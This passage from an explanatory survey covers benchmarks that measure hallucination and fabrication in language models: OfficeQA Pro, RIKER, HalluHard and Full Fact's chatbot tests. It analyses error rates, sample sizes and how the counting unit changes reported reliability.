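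If all 15 official answers are outdated, 11% of the reference answers are wrong, compared with about 3% for SimpleQA, and a system that always found the latest figures could score no more than 88.7%. This would probably mainly affect tests with the whole corpus. Annotators used the oracle pages to write the answers, so a model that reads those pages correctly should reach the official answer even if a later bulletin has replaced it. Outdated answers would therefore make searching look less successful than it is, but they would explain little of the best agent's failure on a third of the questions with the oracle pages.

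### Failures that remain after removing faulty questions

Joshua Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tried to separate models' errors from errors in tests across a much wider range of tasks. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they took samples from 15 popular benchmarks and removed or corrected questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. They found these by inspecting questions that models had apparently got wrong. They call the revised samples "platinum" benchmarks and argue that a reliable model should make no mistakes on a clean test of simple tasks.

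Many of the apparent failures came from faults in the questions, but the leading models of the time still made real mistakes. Some were on elementary-school maths problems, which state every fact needed for the answer, so missing knowledge and failed retrieval can't explain those errors. Wrong reference answers are also an unlikely explanation after the clean-up.

The method misses wrong reference answers that models agree with, because nobody has a reason to inspect those questions. An outdated Treasury figure that every agent finds first is this kind of fault, so properly cleaning OfficeQA Pro would require searching for later revisions of every figure, including those behind answers that models seem to get right.

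### OfficeQA Pro V2 and the latest scores

The questions and answers in OfficeQA have been public since its release, so newer models could have seen them in training. Developers could also have adapted their systems to the Treasury Bulletins. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* (2026) presents a new test, released in August, with 90 questions about different documents, the government's accounts of receipts and expenditures from 1793 to 2024, which run to about 120,000 pages. One question is how much John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793. The page lists the payments using "do." for "ditto", so the model has to recognise which entries refer to Jay.

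Each V2 question draws on an average of 6.7 documents, compared with about two for the Pro set. An AI agent wrote the V2 questions, other agents solved them independently, and people reviewed the questions, answers and evidence. Scoring again requires an exact match.

The three sets differ in difficulty, and V2 also differs in its documents, so a score on one set can't be compared directly with a score on another.

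| Set | System and condition | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full (246 questions), December 2025 | GPT-5.1, parsed oracle pages, no tools | about 70% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 agent, whole corpus, parsed | about 67% |
| Pro (133 questions), March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 agent, parsed oracle pages | 66.9% |
| | GPT-5.4 agent, whole corpus, parsed | 56.4% |
| Pro, July 2026 | GPT-5.5, whole corpus | 52.6% |
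| | Claude Fable 5, whole corpus | 57.9% |
| | Parsewise, whole corpus, official answers | 58.6% |
| V2 (90 questions), August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code | about 45% |
| | Best model in Databricks' agent, Genie | 60.0% |
| | Winner of a contest between university teams | 63.3% |

The gains on the Pro set between March and July look small, but the test conditions may differ. Agentpedia describes the test on which Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% as vision-based, which suggests that the model read the pages as images. In that case, the fairer comparison is with the 48.1% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored in March with PDFs.

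On V2, four leading models scored an average of 37.5% in their developers' own agent software and 52.8% in Genie, which uses Databricks' parser. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.4 points higher in Genie than in Claude Code, at about a ninth of the cost. In Claude Code, it tended to get stuck repeatedly trying to parse the documents, and it cost an average of $37 per question. Genie also searches and uses tools differently from the other software, so the gain can't be attributed to parsing alone.

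Databricks published no oracle results for V2, so it's unknown how many of the failures would remain if the models had the right pages. The kinds of error it describes also appeared in the earlier sets: misread documents, figures from the wrong category, and numbers that don't match across years because the accounting rules changed. Revisions also remain a problem. One V2 question requires Medicare spending for five consecutive years, and the agent has to take each year's figure from a later report that revised it. The reference answers depend on the same search for revisions, and Databricks doesn't estimate how many of them are wrong.

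## Documents generated from known facts in the RIKER studies

OfficeQA Pro takes its reference answers from existing documents, and some of those answers may be out of date. In RIKER, a benchmark from the business software company Kamiwaza AI, a program first makes up the facts and then generates documents that contain them, so the correct answers are known before the documents exist. The program also has a complete record of what the documents leave out, so RIKER can test whether a model invents an answer when the documents don't contain one.

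### From a database to a set of questions

Roig (2025) described the method and its first results in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. The program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, and the relationships between them. It then turns these records into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. Templates vary the tone, section order and standard wording, and the program doesn't use a language model to write the documents.

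All the documents draw on the same lists of people, so an agent who closes a lease can also write a field report and be the subject of an evaluation. If the program chose names at random for each document, a person might be a manager in one and a junior employee in another, and asking which manager gave the most evaluations would make little sense.

The program also generates the questions and gets the answers by querying the database. Each question specifies the form of the reply, such as a number alone, and fixed rules compare the reply with the database. The same reply therefore always gets the same score, and there is no grading model to make errors. But a rule may reject a right answer in an unexpected form, and a template may produce an ambiguous question, so a very low error rate could come from flaws in the test rather than mistakes by the model.

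Models can't have memorised the answers, because the program can generate new documents for every test. To check whether the results depended on a particular set of documents, Roig generated four sets of about 128,000 tokens each and ran four models on all of them. The overall accuracy of the two best models varied by 1.5 percentage points between sets, and the weakest model's accuracy varied by 6.1.

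The tested model receives the whole collection in its prompt, so it doesn't rely on a search program that could miss the evidence. This resembles the oracle condition, except that the model has to find the relevant passage among many others. In the first study, the shortest collection (32,000 tokens) had 110 documents and the longest (200,000 tokens) had 637.

### Extracting, combining and fabricating

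The questions have 12 levels, which test three different abilities.

| Ability | Levels | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1–4 | Find a fact in one document, sometimes with a small inference | How long is a lease, given its start and end dates? |
| Combination | 5–10 | Count, add, compare or list facts from several documents | How many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024? |
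| Resisting fabrication | 11–12 | Recognise that the documents don't contain the answer | What is the monthly rent on a lease that doesn't exist? |

Level 11 questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents. Their names come from the unused part of the program's lists, so they look as plausible as the names in the documents. The only correct reply is "Unknown" or an equivalent. Level 12 questions are about an optional detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease without a pet clause, and the correct reply is "N/A".

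The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model fails. Abstaining is the only correct reply, so this share is also the rate at which the model fails to abstain. A reply that fails for another reason, such as endless repetition, also counts as a fabrication, but Roig found that such failures were rare on these questions.

Roig doesn't count combination errors as hallucinations, because a wrong total can come from an overlooked document or an arithmetic mistake. The broad definition of hallucination does include them.

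### Results for 35 open-weight models

The larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026), tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between one billion and 480 billion parameters. Each ran eight times at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of the next word), and the tests used 172 billion tokens in total. Running the same model on chips from different manufacturers usually changed its overall accuracy by less than one point.

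Fewer models could accept the longer texts. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate any model achieved at each length, with its best temperature and hardware.

| Length of text | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

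GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was far from typical. Even at the shortest length, the median model invented answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

The next table compares the three abilities for six of the models at 32,000 tokens. It uses the settings that gave each model its highest overall accuracy, so GLM 4.5's fabrication rate is slightly higher than in the first table. The first two error columns are 100% minus the scores Roig reports.

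| | Extraction errors | Combination errors | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 1.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 8.9% | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.3% | 8.2% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.9% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.1% | 27.5% | 53.0% |

Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, found 90% of the facts that were in the documents, but it invented answers to 53% of the questions about things the documents didn't mention. GLM 4.5 Air was about as good at finding facts but fabricated only about a ninth as often, because it abstained where Llama answered. Poor reading therefore can't explain most of Llama's fabrications.

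Size doesn't explain the difference either. At their most favourable settings, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters fabricated on 40%, 50% and 27% of the questions, while all the GLM models stayed below 17%. Roig suspects that developers of the better models trained them specifically to resist fabrication. That would fit the results, but the study didn't examine how any of the models were trained.

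### The error rate when the answer is in the text

It is easy to misread the 1.19% as the share of wrong answers that a good model gives when it has the right document. But every question behind that figure is about something the documents don't contain. The error rate for facts that are present comes from the extraction score:

extraction error = 100% − extraction score

MiniMax M2.1 had the highest extraction score at 32,000 tokens, 98.21%, which is an error rate of 1.79%. GLM 4.5 scored 97.72%, an error rate of 2.28%. These error rates are upper limits on the share of wrong answers, because a model also loses credit for replying "Unknown" when the fact is in the documents.

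A user will usually ask some questions that the documents answer and some that they don't. If q is the share of questions without an answer, the overall error rate is

(1 − q) × extraction error + q × fabrication rate

For Llama 4 Maverick, this gives 5.8% if one question in ten has no answer in the documents, and 16.0% if half have none. For GLM 4.5, the result is close to 2% in both cases. A test with questions only about facts in the text would make the two models look almost equally reliable.

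An extraction error rate of about 2% is much lower than GPT-4-Turbo's 14.7% on the FinanceBench evidence pages or the best agent's 33% failure rate on OfficeQA Pro. RIKER's extraction questions are easier, since most ask for a single stated fact, and its documents are cleaner than real ones, with no scanning errors or contradictory figures. But none of the 35 models extracted every fact, even though the facts were in the prompt and the reference answers came straight from the database. The errors are therefore probably mistakes in locating or reading a passage, unnecessary abstentions, and perhaps a few faults in the questions or scoring rules.

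### Longer texts

The lowest fabrication rate rises from 1.19% to 10.25% as the text gets longer, but the two figures come from different models. GLM 4.5, the best model at the shorter lengths, doesn't accept texts of 200,000 tokens, so it was missing from the longest test. Qwen3 Next 80B, from Alibaba, was tested at all three lengths, and its rate rose much less, from 7.04% to 7.99% and then 10.25%.

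Other models got much worse as the texts got longer. GLM 4.6 had the same fabrication rate as Qwen3 Next at 32,000 tokens, but its rate rose to 13.75% at 128,000 and 69.53% at 200,000, although its developer advertises it for texts of that length. At 200,000 tokens, it also found only 58% of the facts that were present. A few weak models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but their overall accuracy generally fell.

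Longer document collections reduce a model's ability to combine facts more than its ability to find them. Qwen3 Coder 480B's score on questions that require combining facts fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000, while it could still extract 82% of individual facts. In a longer collection, the model has to find and include more documents, and a single omission can make a total wrong.

### Temperature and the choice of the best setting

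Developers often set the temperature to zero for factual work, so that the model always chooses the most probable next token. Roig argues against doing this automatically, partly because a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 (53%) combinations of model, text length and hardware.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the four temperatures count as "higher", so if temperature had no effect, one of them should come out best about 75% of the time. Zero came out best more often than the remaining 25% or so. The differences between temperatures were also usually small compared with the differences between models.

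There is clearer evidence that a model that starts repeating itself at a temperature of zero may never stop. With 200,000 tokens of text, GLM 4.7 repeated itself endlessly in 2.59% of its replies at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature one. Such replies are useless, but they usually aren't hallucinations.

Each model was tested at several settings, and GLM 4.5's headline rate of 1.19% is its lowest across all temperatures and types of hardware. At temperature zero, its rate was 1.59% on Nvidia chips and 1.88% on AMD chips. These percentages are consistent with 126 questions asked eight times each, or 1,008 replies. The three rates would then correspond to about 12, 16 and 19 fabricated answers, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

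Choosing the lowest of several error rates tends to pick a lucky result, which makes the model look better than it usually performs. Suppose a model's true rate is 2% at every temperature. The model then has an 8% chance of making no errors on 126 questions, since 0.98¹²⁶ is about 0.08. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one is free of errors rises to 28%. The real effect is smaller because the model answered the same questions at every temperature, so its attempts were not independent.

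Roig presents these figures as best cases and warns that rates will be higher in practice. Using best cases is a reasonable way to look for the lowest possible rate, as long as 1.19% isn't treated as a forecast. It also makes the finding that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens rather fragile, since Qwen3 Next was only a quarter of a percentage point over that limit.

### Zero errors on 11 questions

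In the first study, GLM 4.5 had a fabrication rate of zero at 32,000 tokens. That test had only 110 questions, about a tenth of which asked for something absent from the documents. The published percentages fit 11 such questions, each asked eight times, so the zero rate is based on 88 replies.

To see how much this proves, suppose that a model's true rate is r and that its replies are independent. The chance of no errors in n replies is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

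(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The solution is therefore

r ≈ 3/n

With 88 replies, the true rate could still be about 3.4%. Even this is too optimistic, because asking the same question eight times provides less information than asking eight different questions. If a model always gave the same reply to the same question, there would be only 11 independent results, and a true rate of about 24% would still be plausible. (The approximation 3/n is slightly too high for so small a number and gives 27%.)

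Roig ran a larger test in the same study, with four sets of 150 questions about absent facts. GLM 4.5 fabricated answers to 2.1% of them, with rates from 1.2% to 2.7% in individual sets. (The paper gives the length of the text as both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but the number of tokens used fits the shorter length.) A model with a true rate of 2.1% would make no errors in 88 independent replies about 15% of the time, so the zero and the later 1.19% don't conflict.

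Small samples can also make a model look much worse than it is. Qwen3 Next fabricated on 40.9% of the 11 questions at 32,000 tokens, but on only 9.6% of a larger set at 128,000. Roig attributes the first figure to the small number of questions, and in March the same model's fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was 7.04%.

### Newer models and closed models

Neither of Roig's studies included closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which only their developers can run or license. In June, *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) added some of OpenAI's closed models, along with newer open-weight models. Its tests covered 91 models and settings at 32,000 tokens and 54 at 200,000. Lewis averaged each result over several runs instead of choosing the best.

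| | Extraction errors, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 1.6% | 15.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 0.3% | 28.4% | 27.4% | 32.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 5.7% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 69.5% |

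In June, 18 of the 54 models and settings had rates below 10% at 200,000 tokens, which no model had achieved about three months earlier. The best had rates of 0.3%, with no sign of a rise as the text got longer. None reached zero at any length.

In these results, finding facts and resisting fabrication are even more clearly separate abilities. Qwen3.6-27B had the best extraction score of all, but reasoning doubled its fabrication rate on questions about absent facts, from 14.4% to more than 25%. Reasoning usually reduces fabrication. It cut GPT-5.4's rate to a tenth, although the model extracted slightly fewer facts with it.

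Lewis also found a smaller effect of length on fabrication than Roig did. Scores on these questions fell by an average of 2.8% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 16.5% for combination questions. Averaging may also affect the rates. GLM 4.5's rate at 128,000 tokens was 6.2% in June, about twice its best result in March, although the two rates at 32,000 tokens were the same.

These results come from a small group of people with business ties. Roig works for Kamiwaza, and Lewis works for Signal65, an analyst firm that supplied computers for Roig's studies and published the June results in partnership with Kamiwaza. A company that sells AI systems to businesses benefits if its customers worry about untested models, though it has no obvious reason to favour one of these models over another. Roig promised to publish the documents, questions and raw replies, which would let others check the scoring.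 The June tests left out Claude and Gemini, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4.

### Whether fabrication is unavoidable

Roig concludes that language models hallucinate in answers about documents "substantially, and unavoidably". The March results support "substantially" for most open-weight models available at the end of 2025, but they can't support "unavoidably", because a test of existing models doesn't show what a better one could do.

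A model can always avoid fabrication by abstaining, so the useful test is whether it can avoid fabrication and still extract the facts that are present. The lower bound on recall errors doesn't rule out doing both. For Level 11 questions, an ordinary text search would show that the name in the question never occurs in the documents, so a system could abstain.

Some models have scored zero on other tests, but those tests measure different things. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used DDR-Bench to let models explore databases of hospital records, wearable sensor data, and company accounts without a specific question. The researchers then checked 1,850 of the findings that ten models reported.

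A finding counted as a hallucination if it was true but didn't follow from anything the model had seen. For example, some models attributed a change in a company's finances to an acquisition that the data didn't mention. Others saw only part of a patient's medication list and filled in drugs that doctors often prescribe for the same condition. A separate error analysis covered false findings, such as a fall reported as a rise, so a model could score zero for hallucination and still state falsehoods.

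Every model had a rate above zero on at least one of the three databases. Average rates ranged from 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.69% for Qwen3 Next. Liu and colleagues write that the rate was zero for most models, but their results show zeros only for particular databases.

HALC-Bench is more similar to RIKER's questions about absent facts. According to Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, it presents 204 claims about figures that a company's earnings call never mentioned, such as a specific amount of carbon emissions for the software company DocuSign. The call's transcript appears among many others, some of which discuss similar figures for other companies. The correct reply is always "not mentioned". A reply of "no" counts as a hallucination because it implies that the transcript gives a different figure, though a model might answer "no" simply because the claim has no support.

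Claude Fable 5 answered all 204 questions correctly in the August 2026 results. It used the tools in Claude Code to search an 850,000-token file, whereas most of the other models read the text in their prompts, so its perfect score reflects both the model and its search tools. GPT-5.5 read a million tokens directly and scored 98.1%, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 33.3%. Because every question has the same correct reply, the test doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 would have found figures that a transcript did contain.

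The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate behind each of these zeros. The limits in the table assume independent results, and the DDR-Bench sample is the average for one model on one database.

| Zero result | Sample | Highest plausible rate (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 in the first RIKER study | 88 replies to 11 questions | 3.4% |
| A model on one DDR-Bench database | about 62 findings | 4.8% |
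| Claude Fable 5 on HALC-Bench | 204 replies | 1.5% |

All three limits are above 1.19%, the best result Roig reported in March, so none of these tests shows a lower rate than RIKER did. Qwen3.5-397B's 0.3% in June is better evidence that the rate can fall, though it isn't zero.

A low hallucination rate on one kind of document is also weak evidence about the rate in other situations. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models on more than 60,000 nonexistent terms derived from real concepts. Average hallucination rates reached 86.7% in some cases. Even frontier models failed to abstain, especially when the wording treated the term as real. That benchmark tests whether models recognise the limits of their own knowledge, whereas a model in a RIKER test can search the documents and find that a name is missing.

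No finite test can confirm that a model never fabricates, but a large enough test can put a low upper limit on the rate. To show with 95% confidence that a model fabricates less than 0.1% of the time, a researcher would need about 3,000 different questions about facts absent from the documents, with no errors. RIKER's program could easily generate that many.

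## Long answers with and without web search in HalluHard

In most of the tests described so far, the model gives one short answer and a grader compares it with a reference answer. But chatbots often write several paragraphs, and no reference answer could cover every statement in them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims. A checking program then finds each source and compares it with the claim.

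### Three-turn conversations with citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is about a mechanic on trial for assault. The night before the alleged crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to explain whether the court can admit the witness's testimony. The research questions come from abstracts of scientific papers, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. All the papers and guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, so they could have been in the tested models' training data.

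After each of the first two replies, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question. The tested model receives the whole conversation each time. The instructions for legal questions require a citation at the end of every sentence that relies on an outside source.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 of the 250 questions in each of law, research and medicine, and sampled five claims from each reply, which gave up to 1,500 claims per subject. They ran all 200 programming conversations, so each model's results come from 500 of the 950 conversations.

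### Whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim

The checker, built on GPT-5-mini, searches the web in up to five rounds for each claim, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects the relevant passages. It then applies two tests:

- Citation existence: the cited source exists, and the details in the citation are correct.
- Citation support: the source fully supports the claim.

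A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either test. If the citation fails the existence test, the claim automatically fails the support test.

An example on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* shows why both tests are necessary. A model recommends SimpleQA as a simple benchmark and correctly cites the paper that introduced it. But the model says the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper was real would miss the error.

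For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is

H = hallucinated claims / claims that the checker could extract and verify × 100%

The checker extracts only claims that have a citation, and it skips hedges and admissions of uncertainty. H is therefore similar to the error rate among attempts, except that it doesn't count false sentences without a citation.

A claim can fail the check without being false. A model may describe a real finding but attribute it to the wrong paper, or make a small mistake in the citation. The checker rejected one citation for giving an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, but a human marker accepted it.

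Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to check more than 120 claims from ten replies on research questions. The checker agreed with their consensus on whether the citation existed for 97.0% of claims, and on whether it supported the claim for 87.9%. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The checker was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Even if every disagreement about support were a claim it had wrongly rejected, and such errors were equally common across the benchmark, a measured hallucination rate of 30% would fall only to about 18%, so checker errors can't explain most of the failures.

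### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table shows the models' hallucination rates, measured as a share of claims for the first three subjects and as a share of whole replies for programming.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
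| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, to the lowest of the 17 configurations tested. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking both improved most in research and medicine. With search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse in law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

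Models make far fewer errors on easier material. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had hallucination rates as low as about 1% without search, so long answers don't have to contain many errors. HalluHard is harder because it combines specialised subjects with a demand for exact citations. Its lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%, is the best result for models released in the second half of 2025, and later models could go below it.

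### Better citations and unsupported claims

For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two tests separately. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims that failed the existence test fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that failed the support test fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

These figures overlap because a claim with a bad citation fails both tests. Subtracting the rate of existence failures from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it. The last column of the table gives these claims as a share of all claims with a valid citation.

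| | Bad citation | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both tests | Unsupported, among valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% | 49% |

Search removed most of the bad citations for both models. But for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of all claims that cited a real source but weren't supported by it hardly changed (47.2% and 46.2%). With search, the model cited many more real sources, and a smaller share of the claims citing them was unsupported, though that share was still about half.

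A single search result can confirm a paper's title and authors, but confirming a detailed claim usually requires reading the paper. Fan and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the pattern without search. Titles appear in many places online, so they come up often in training data, but the details of a paper may appear only in its full text.

### Why a search condition is not an oracle condition

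An unsupported claim about a real source can result from poor retrieval or from misuse of what the model retrieved. The model may have seen only an abstract or a short extract and filled in the rest from memory, or it may have had the right passage and misread or exaggerated it. HalluHard can't distinguish these causes because its checker compares the claim with the source, not with the parts of the source that the model read.

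The models probably made many of their unsupported claims about research because they hadn't read the full papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Fan and colleagues also observed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore come partly from citing pages it could read in full.

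An oracle test such as FinanceBench's gives the model the relevant pages, so errors can't come from failing to open them. With search, the model has to find a suitable source, open it and use it correctly, and the 30.2% includes failures at every step. To measure the residual error, researchers could supply the full text of the relevant papers, guidelines and court decisions. A record of what the model retrieved, like the one in AgenticFinBench, would also help distinguish a missing source from a misused one.

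Search agents sometimes find the evidence and don't use it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study by researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. They tested agents on BrowseComp, whose questions require many steps of web browsing. When relevant evidence appeared in the search results, the agents used it less than a third of the time. More than half of their queries came from the models' own reasoning instead of earlier results.

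The researchers then kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the answers. MiniMax M2.5, which had answered 44.5% of the questions correctly from memory, now got only 8.0% right. The fruitless search evidently led it to drop answers it would otherwise have got right. Some of these may have become abstentions, so the fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in hallucination. The result still shows that a model can do worse with search than without it, as happened with keyword search in MoNaCo.

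### Counting by claim or by answer

HalluHard evaluates each programming reply as a whole because code rarely includes citations, and a function that seems not to exist may be defined elsewhere in the reply. The checker marks the reply as a hallucination if it finds at least one error of certain kinds. These include installing a software package that doesn't exist and calling a function that a real package lacks, such as "read_jsonl" in the Python package pandas.

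The 30.2% average therefore combines rates per claim in three subjects with a rate per reply in the fourth. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus 4.5 with search hallucinated in about 30% of "cases", but a case can be either a single claim or a whole reply, depending on the subject.

The choice of unit can change a rate enormously. If each claim has a probability r of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer with k claims contains at least one error is

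1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, of answers with 20 claims contain at least one error. A developer could truthfully report either 1% or 18% for the same model.

Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that knows little about a topic is likely to get several claims about it wrong. In the most extreme case, the 20 claims in an answer would be either all right or all wrong, and only 1% of answers would contain an error. If no answer ever had more than one wrong claim, 20% of answers would contain an error. The result for independent errors is close to this upper limit.

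With web search, 29.6% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions failed. The ten replies the students checked contained about 12 claims each. If Opus 4.5's replies contained as many claims and its errors were independent, 98.5% of them would include at least one failed claim. If the errors clustered in certain replies, that figure would be lower, though not below 29.6%.

In programming, 29.0% of the same model's replies contained an error. If each reply had 20 installation commands, imports and function calls that could be wrong, and errors were independent, the error rate per item would be only 1.7%. The model's almost identical scores in research and programming represent very different levels of reliability.

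Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer also affects how to interpret the results for reasoning. Without reasoning, 46.4% of GPT-5.2's legal claims failed, compared with 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning can increase the risk of hallucination by producing longer answers with more claims. Extra claims make an answer more likely to contain an error, but they raise the error rate per claim only if they are less reliable than the rest.

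### Errors carried from one reply to the next

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' own earlier mistakes. A model receives its previous replies along with each new question, so if it invents a source in its first reply, it may cite that source again.

HalluHard counted these repetitions for seven models on research questions. Depending on the model, 3.7% to 20.5% of the incorrect references in the first reply reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

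With so few repetitions, copied references are unlikely to explain much of the increase for a model like Opus 4.5. An early error can also have indirect effects, for example when the follow-up question builds on a false claim. But the follow-up questions may be harder, since they tend to ask for more detail about what the model has already discussed. Researchers could test whether earlier mistakes contribute by correcting them in the first reply and then asking the same follow-up question. If the error rate in the next reply fell, the earlier mistakes would be at least partly responsible.

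In programming, the hallucination rate fell in later turns. The conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to a specific problem, such as fixing one function. Fan and colleagues think narrower tasks give the model fewer opportunities to make things up. Measuring the rate per reply may exaggerate the improvement, because shorter code has fewer places for an error even if each line is just as likely to be wrong.

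### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions to find out when models abstain. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for real but obscure works and for invented ones. One template asks who wrote a certain paper, which either has fewer than 50 citations or doesn't exist. The models abstained more often on invented works and had more trouble with the obscure real ones.

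An obscure paper may appear in the training data often enough for its title to seem familiar, but not often enough for the model to learn who wrote it. HalluHard's website calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which the question seems answerable and the model fills in missing details with likely ones. In Anthropic's study, familiar names could mislead Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same way.

The programming results follow a similar pattern. GPT-5 without reasoning made errors in 28.7% of its replies about Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, compared with 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala.

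However, the PhantomBench results showed that models don't reliably recognise invented subjects. The benchmark's terms may have seemed familiar because they came from real concepts, whereas a model's training data would contain nothing that corresponds to a wholly invented painting.

With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models abstained less often. All the models abstained much more on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers, where they could leave out what they didn't know without saying so.

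## Wrong answers from models that know the facts

A model can have correct figures and still give a wrong answer. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports on ten weeks in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures, but on 4 August Google's Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out how it got there, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study:

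14,526 (arrivals reported up to 1 August) − 2,316 (arrivals in July) = 12,210

The subtraction is right, but the first figure includes 1 August. The answer covers January to June plus that one day, so it is too high by the number of people who arrived that day. Some of the agents that misread Treasury tables made a similar mistake by using fiscal years instead of calendar years.

Other errors in the study look more like missing or outdated knowledge. On 15 September, the Chinese model DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A third kind is harder to classify. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. These models presumably had the fact on the days they answered incorrectly, unless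 they relied on web searches that returned different pages.

Researchers can tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it by asking for the fact on its own and then asking a question that depends on it.

### Two candidates and one deciding fact

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with Scientist QA, a test of 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists. In one example, the model must choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. The question describes a prominent theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, which could be either man, and adds that he never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein did, so the answer is Witten.

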